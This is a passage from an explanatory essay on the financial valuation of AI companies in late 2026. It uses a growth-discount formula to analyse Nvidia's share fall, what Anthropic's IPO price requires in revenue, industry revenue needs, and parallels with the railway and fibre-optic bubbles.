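Firms that adopted AI early and reorganised around it should also outperform similar firms that adopted it later. The argument would be much weaker if those that did so in 2023 and 2024 had no advantage by about 2029, or if TFP growth stayed near 1% a year for several years after most firms had adopted AI and finished reorganising. Weak TFP growth in 2025 counts against it much less, because few businesses had used AI long enough to finish reorganising.

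## What share prices can and cannot show

Productivity statistics may take years to show how much AI adds to output, but investors have to decide now what an AI company is worth. Its share price depends on how much cash they expect the company to produce and on the return they demand for waiting and taking the risk. The price alone doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

### A formula with two explanations

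Suppose a company will pay its owners an amount of cash C next year, the payment will grow at a rate g every year after that, and investors demand a yearly return of r. The company's value today, V, follows in four steps:

1. An investor who buys the company for V receives C at the end of the first year.
2. The company then looks just as it did a year earlier, except that every future payment is larger by a factor of 1 + g. It is therefore worth V(1 + g).
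3. To earn a return of r, the investor needs C + V(1 + g) = V(1 + r).
4. Subtracting V(1 + g) from both sides gives C = V(r − g).

Therefore

V = C / (r − g)

| Case | Return demanded | Growth | Value of a company that pays $100 next year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 9% | 5% | $2,500 |
| Investors demand a higher return | 10% | 5% | $2,000 |
| Investors expect slower growth | 9% | 4% | $2,000 |

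A fall in a company's share price from $2,500 to $2,000 could mean that investors expect less from its products or that they have become less willing to fund it, and the price alone does not show which.

The formula works only if r is larger than g. No company can outgrow the economy forever, so analysts usually forecast a young company's first years separately and apply the formula to later years.

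A one-point change matters most when r and g are close together. If the gap widens from 2 points to 3, the company loses a third of its value, compared with 11% if it widens from 8 to 9. This is why small changes of opinion can move shares in fast-growing companies so much.

### Evidence that can separate them

| Evidence | If prospects improve | If financing gets easier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit forecasts | Rise | Stay the same at first |
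| Government bond yields | Stay the same or rise | Often fall |
| Credit spreads | Narrow mainly for companies with better prospects | Narrow for most risky borrowers |
| Price relative to current profit | Rises until profit catches up | Rises, and profit may never catch up |

Bond yields are evidence against the idea that falling interest rates drove AI shares up in 2026. US rates climbed late in the summer, yet the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index set a record on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that the ten-year US government yield was still 5.02% on 4 December. AI shares could have risen despite higher government yields if investors demanded a smaller extra return for the risk of owning them, though economists can only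 estimate that extra return.

Profit forecasts support the case for better prospects, but they depend partly on financing. Nvidia expects revenue of roughly $130 billion in the quarter to January, and some of that will come from neoclouds that have to borrow to buy from Nvidia.

The price-to-earnings ratio, which divides a company's market value by its yearly profit, allows a comparison with the dot-com peak.

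| | March 2000 | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 (500 large US companies), price relative to annualised quarterly profit | About 27 | About 20 |
| Ten-year US government bond yield | About 6.2% | 5.0% |
| Leading equipment supplier, price relative to yearly profit | Cisco: about 140 | Nvidia: 22 at its October peak, 12 on 20 November |

The S&P 500 ratio for 2026 is a rough estimate. It is based on profits of about $70 per index unit in the third quarter of 2025, increased by the 31% rise that 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 AI芯片股领跌美股市场* (2026) reports for the following year. The Nvidia ratios use the company's latest quarterly profit multiplied by four.

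Cisco's price of 140 times profit made sense only if r exceeded g by less than one percentage point forever, assuming the company could pay out all its profit. Nvidia's price in the autumn of 2026 required less extreme assumptions. *Nvidia Sinks 7% on Delayed 10-Q* (Hanson, 2026) reports that by 7 December, after further falls, the price was under ten times forecast profit.

This is good evidence that investors have not valued Nvidia as they valued Cisco in 2000. It is much weaker evidence that the shares are cheap, because the ratio of price to profit doesn't show whether the profit will last. American housebuilders traded at less than ten times profit in 2005, shortly before easy mortgage credit ended and most of that profit disappeared. Nvidia's profit could also shrink if AI developers and neoclouds lost their funding, and a price of 12 times the old profit might turn out to be 25 times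 the new one.

### Nvidia in the autumn of 2026

Nvidia's shares closed at $125.53 on 20 November 2026, three days after the company reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled. *Nvidia plunges 14% amid SEC probe* (Ma, 2026) reports that the company had lost about $2.7 trillion of market value since the October peak. With about 24 billion shares, Nvidia was still worth about $3.0 trillion, so it had lost a little under half its value.

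The formula can be used to estimate how much opinion had to change. Nvidia's latest quarterly profit, annualized, is about $260 billion. If that stands in for next year's cash, the gap between r and g widened from 4.5 percentage points to 8.6. General interest rates cannot explain much of this, because a rise of 0.4 points, roughly what they added to Oracle's borrowing cost over a year, would have reduced Nvidia's value by only 8%.

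Investors must therefore have demanded a much higher return for owning Nvidia in particular, or lowered their forecasts. If the gap had stayed at 4.5 points, the same fall would mean they had cut their estimate of Nvidia's sustainable annual profit from $260 billion to about $138 billion. They could have lowered that estimate even though revenue had doubled, because a company can have a record quarter just before its customers run short of money.

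Several possible causes arrived within a few weeks of one another.

| Date | What happened | Share prices that day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 November | Investors feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached a record 12.7% a year | Nasdaq Composite −5.5%, Nvidia −9%, AMD −17% |
| 12 November | Nvidia announced the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over a relationship that had raised national security concerns | |
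| 17 November | Nvidia reported record revenue, and the press reported a regulator's inquiry into the company | |
| 20 November | Reuters reported that the inquiry concerned accounting | Nvidia −14% |
| 23 November | Nvidia's board reinstated Huang | Nvidia up more than 32% during trading |

Nvidia's shares had fallen for seven straight weeks by 20 November, so the decline began about a month before the election. Neither the vote nor the resignation can have started it, although investors may have anticipated the vote. Some of the later events happened on the same day, and each could affect the price in more than one way. Slower data centre construction would reduce chip sales and also make lenders more nervous about neoclouds. Huang's departure raised doubts about Nvidia's management and its access to the Chinese market. The share price reflects the combined effect of these causes, so it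 cannot show how much each contributed to the fall.

Comparing companies' share prices narrows the possible explanations a little. On 5 November, an index of semiconductor shares fell 12%, more than Nvidia's shares did, so investors were worried about the whole industry that day.

The reinstatement is more informative about Nvidia itself, because the company announced it before trading began on a Monday. *Nvidia Stock Surges Over 32% on Jensen Huang's Reinstatement as CEO* (Manfredi, 2026) and *Nvidia restores Jensen Huang as president and CEO, shares jump 32.7%* (Inquisitr, 2026) both report that the shares rose by more than 32%. The gain was about $41 a share, more than a third of what the shares had lost since October. Nvidia's products and customers can hardly have changed over one weekend.

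Even this jump did not isolate Huang's value to the company. According to Huamani and Madhani (2026), in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, President Trump said that he had intervened and that his administration had assured Nvidia there were no security concerns about Huang's return. Some of the jump probably reflected relief that the government supported Nvidia. The rest of the US market also rallied.

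### A clearer case in December

AI shares fell again on 4 December, and the pattern of price changes is more informative this time. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months and nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter. The figures below come from Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as OpenAI Sinks Tech Stocks* and, for AMD, from Deutscher (2026), *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*.

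| Company | Change on 4 December | Connection with OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoreWeave | −12.2% | Rents chips to it |
| Oracle | −9.5% | Has a $300 billion data centre contract with it |
| AMD | About −8% | Sells it chips |
| Nvidia | −7.8% | Supplier and shareholder |
| Anthropic | +4.1% | Competitor |

Government bond yields fell that day, which should have raised share prices. *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Higher interest rates or a general loss of investor confidence would not have produced this pattern. It fits the view of Luke Lango, an analyst quoted by Kiplinger, that demand was probably shifting away from OpenAI rather than collapsing.

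Nvidia also delayed its quarterly report that day, citing weaknesses in its financial controls (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*). But AMD and Broadcom fell about as much without any such problem, so the delay probably explains little of Nvidia's fall.

Financing still played a part. Nebius fell 11.5%, although its best-known contracts are with Microsoft and Meta, which suggests that investors were worried about indebted neoclouds in general. OpenAI had also reportedly cut its funding round target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation to $1.25 trillion. Slow sales soon make investors reluctant to fund a developer, leaving it with less money to rent computing.

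### What Anthropic's price requires

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion before the banks bought extra shares under their option, more than the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

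Seven chip and cloud companies bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price. They provided 22% of the combined total, so outside investors mattered far more to this price than to the one in OpenAI's February round. Zinner (2026) notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* that $12.5 billion of the suppliers' money, from Google and AMD, replaced financing they had already promised.

Anthropic's shares first traded at $111.50, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), but closed that day at $97.17. This was still 17% above the offer price on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), so investors were not buying all shares indiscriminately.

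News reports disagreed about Anthropic's market value. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, which implies about 18 billion shares. Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gives $1.3 trillion at $97 a share, which implies about 13.4 billion. Reports for 3 December also differed, at similar share prices. ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gives nearly $2.2 trillion, and 东方财富网's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) gives $1.57 trillion.

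The lower share count probably leaves out the unlisted Class N shares held by Amazon and Google, which together own 28% of Anthropic. Removing 28% from 18 billion leaves 13 billion, close to the lower count. Class N shares carry the same claim on profits as ordinary shares, so the higher count is better for judging the price. By that count, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion at its first close.

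**The revenue behind the price.** Suppose investors want 10% a year, Anthropic pays them nothing for five years, and its cash then grows by 4% a year for ever. At $1.75 trillion:

1. After five years at 10%, the company has to be worth $1.75 trillion × 1.1⁵ = $2.82 trillion.
2. By the formula, its cash in the sixth year has to be $2.82 trillion × (10% − 4%) = $169 billion.
3. If it keeps 25% of its revenue as cash for shareholders, it needs revenue of $676 billion.

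| Value today | Cash needed in year six | Revenue at a 15% margin | Revenue at a 25% margin | Revenue at a 35% margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1.3 trillion | $126 billion | $838 billion | $502 billion | $359 billion |
| $1.75 trillion | $169 billion | $1,127 billion | $676 billion | $483 billion |
| $2.2 trillion | $213 billion | $1,417 billion | $850 billion | $607 billion |

In the middle case, Anthropic would need a third more revenue than Alphabet has now and a similar profit margin. Alphabet's third-quarter profit was 26% of its revenue, excluding losses on its shareholdings. Anthropic's revenue would have to rise tenfold from the third quarter's annual rate of $67.8 billion, or by about 50% a year. Few companies of this size have sustained such growth, though it would be slow for Anthropic, which has just grown 47% in one quarter.

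The margin is harder to achieve, because a 25% after-tax margin leaves about 68% of revenue for all costs, and Anthropic spent 58% on computing alone in the third quarter. It would need to spend a much smaller share of its revenue on training models.

The discount rate matters as much as either. If investors wanted a return of 8% a year, the middle case would need revenue of $411 billion, and at 12% it would need $987 billion. Two people who agree about Anthropic's products could therefore disagree about whether $1.75 trillion is cheap.

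PitchBook (2026) reached a similar answer using a different method. It calculated that Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with a gross margin of 40% to 50%. Scaling that revenue in proportion to a valuation of $1.75 trillion gives $626 billion to $816 billion.

Anthropic's cash makes the requirement somewhat easier to meet. It held about $131 billion before the offering and expects to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds. The total is 14% of $1.75 trillion, though the company will probably spend much of it on computing. It may also issue more shares to staff and investors, which would raise the revenue needed to justify the price of each existing share.

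Sales growth explains most of the rise in Anthropic's valuation since the spring. Fortune (2026) put the company's annualised revenue at $47 billion in May, so revenue had grown about 44% by the third quarter. Excluding the money raised in the offering, the company's value rose about 69%, so investors were also paying about 17% more for each dollar of revenue. They may have expected faster growth. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

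Short-term movements are much harder to justify. The shares fell to $73.85 in the week after the listing and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives a price of $119.68 on 3 December, 62% above the low, and the shares rose again the next day. In the formula, narrowing the gap between r and g from 6 percentage points to 3.7 raises the value by 62%. Nobody can estimate Anthropic's long-run growth to within two percentage points, so the price can move this far without anyone making an obvious mistake.

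Some buying has nothing to do with forecasts. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's expected entry into the Nasdaq 100 could push its shares higher. Funds that track the index would have to buy them whatever the price. Anthropic's public offering covered only about 6% of the company, so a modest change in demand can move the price a lot.

### How much revenue would repay the building?

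The same method works for the whole industry. In September 2025, the consultancy Bain estimated that AI companies would need $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing needed to meet expected demand, and that they would fall $800 billion short. The estimate depends on three main assumptions.

Bain's assumption of $500 billion a year in spending is already out of date. In the autumn of 2026, four hyperscalers alone were spending $620 billion to $830 billion a year on AI. If Bain's other assumptions hold, they would need $2.5 trillion to $3.3 trillion of revenue.

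Bain's ratio of four dollars of revenue to each dollar of capital expenditure is based on what cloud companies had been able to sustain. One way to check it is to start from the return investors want. Suppose a cloud provider spends $100 billion on equipment that lasts five years, and its investors want 10% a year. It has to pay them $26.4 billion in each of the five years. If 40 cents of each dollar customers spend is left to pay for equipment, as in the insurer's subscription example, customers have to spend $66 billion a year.

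| Assumption changed | Customers' yearly spending needed for each $100 billion of equipment |
| --- | --- |
| None | $66 billion |
| Equipment lasts three years | $101 billion |
| Equipment lasts eight years | $47 billion |
| Investors accept 6% | $59 billion |
| 60 cents of each dollar is left for equipment | $44 billion |

A company that buys this much every year has five years' worth of equipment in use at once, so it needs five times $66 billion, or $330 billion, in revenue a year. That is $3.30 of revenue for each dollar of yearly spending, not far below Bain's $4. At the hyperscalers' current rate of spending, the revenue needed is between $2.0 trillion and $2.7 trillion a year. Emerson and colleagues at BCG estimate $2.6 trillion, which is within that range.

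The cost of capital matters less here than how long the equipment stays useful and how much of each dollar of revenue reaches its owners. Cheaper financing would therefore help less than longer-lasting chips or cheaper electricity.

Bain estimated an $800 billion revenue gap even after assuming that businesses would move all their in-house computing to the cloud and spend their savings from AI on more AI. The estimate leaves out much of what people might pay for products that don't exist yet, so it is not a forecast of losses. Companies can also close the gap by building less. However, moving in-house computing to the cloud would raise cloud revenue even if no customer had gained from AI.

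JPMorgan's analysts reached a far lower figure in November 2025. They calculated that the industry would need about $650 billion in revenue every year, in perpetuity, to earn a 10% return on its investments through 2030. Chips bought by 2030 will not earn money forever, so the industry would also have to pay for replacements.

Outside customers were spending about $130 billion to $260 billion a year on AI in late 2026. That spending would have to grow 67% to 98% a year to reach $2 trillion in 2030. Anthropic has recently grown much faster than that, while OpenAI's annualised revenue has been flat for two months. These calculations give the growth required, but they don't rule it out.

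### Profits without more output

Even a share price based entirely on sound profit forecasts doesn't show that AI will make the economy more productive. A company can raise its profits by producing more, but also by charging more for what it already produces or paying less for labour.

Suppose an AI service costs $30 to supply and is worth $100 to each customer.

| | Several competing developers | One dominant developer |
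| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | $35 | $90 |
| Developer's profit per customer | $5 | $60 |
| Customer's gain | $65 | $10 |
| Combined gain | $70 | $70 |

The dominant developer is worth twelve times as much to its shareholders, although the service does the same work. Investors who expect one company to win most of the market will pay a high price for its shares, and a price war could reduce the value of those shares while leaving customers better off. Anthropic's gain on 4 December may have come partly from investors expecting that a weaker OpenAI would make it easier for Anthropic to keep its prices high.

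Cutting wages can have a similar effect. Suppose an insurer pays its clerks $100 million a year. It starts spending $10 million a year on AI, cuts the wage bill to $70 million by dismissing some of the clerks, and settles the same number of claims. Its pre-tax profit rises by $20 million a year. If investors value the insurer at 20 times pre-tax profit, its market value rises by $400 million with no change in output.

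Such transfers have been large before. In *How the Wealth Was Won*, Daniel Greenwald, Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson estimated that about 40% of the rise in the value of US corporate shares between 1989 and 2017 came from shareholders receiving a larger part of what companies produced, mainly at workers' expense. Economic growth accounted for 25%. The rest came from lower interest rates and from investors accepting a smaller reward for risk.

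Profits at S&P 500 companies rose by 31% in a year in which US output per hour rose by about 2%, and labour's share of business output was recently at a record low. AI may not be the main reason for the rise in profits. Higher energy prices raised some companies' profits, and chip makers earned a great deal from other companies' spending on data centres, which the buyers deduct from their own profits only gradually.

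### When use grew and investors lost

The opposite can also happen, with a technology transforming the economy while its investors lose money.

British investors put a lot of money into railways in the 1840s. In an index compiled by the economists Gareth Campbell and John Turner, railway shares roughly doubled between early 1843 and the summer of 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Prices fell even though the public was still interested in trains.

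| British railways | 1844 | 1850 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passengers a year | About 25 million | About 67 million |
| Miles of line | About 2,200 | About 6,100 |
| Passengers per mile of line | About 11,000 | About 11,000 |

Passenger numbers and the length of the network both almost tripled, so the average mile carried no more people than before. Many of the new lines competed with one another or served smaller towns. Investors had correctly predicted how popular railways would become, but they overestimated how much each line would earn.

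The fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s had a worse mismatch. Industry executives often claimed that internet traffic doubled every hundred days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, found that it was roughly doubling every year. At that rate, traffic grows eightfold in three years, compared with nearly 2,000-fold at the claimed rate. Companies that built for the higher rate ended up with far more cable than they could use, even though demand was growing fast.

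They then competed by cutting prices. If use rises fourfold while the price per unit falls by 90%, revenue falls by 60%. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the business for $250 million. Shares in Level 3, a rival that survived, fell from about $130 in 2000 to less than $5 in 2002.

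Equipment suppliers suffered too, not only those, like Lucent, that had lent heavily to their customers. Cisco's shares lost more than 80% of their value between 2000 and 2002 and did not regain their peak until December 2025, by which time the company's yearly revenue had tripled.

AI data centres had no such glut in late 2026, when customers were still taking up new capacity almost as fast as cloud companies could install it. If one develops, it should clear sooner than the fibre glut did, because chips go out of date in years while cable lasts for decades. For the same reason, buyers of failed AI companies would get less for their money than the buyers of Global Crossing did.
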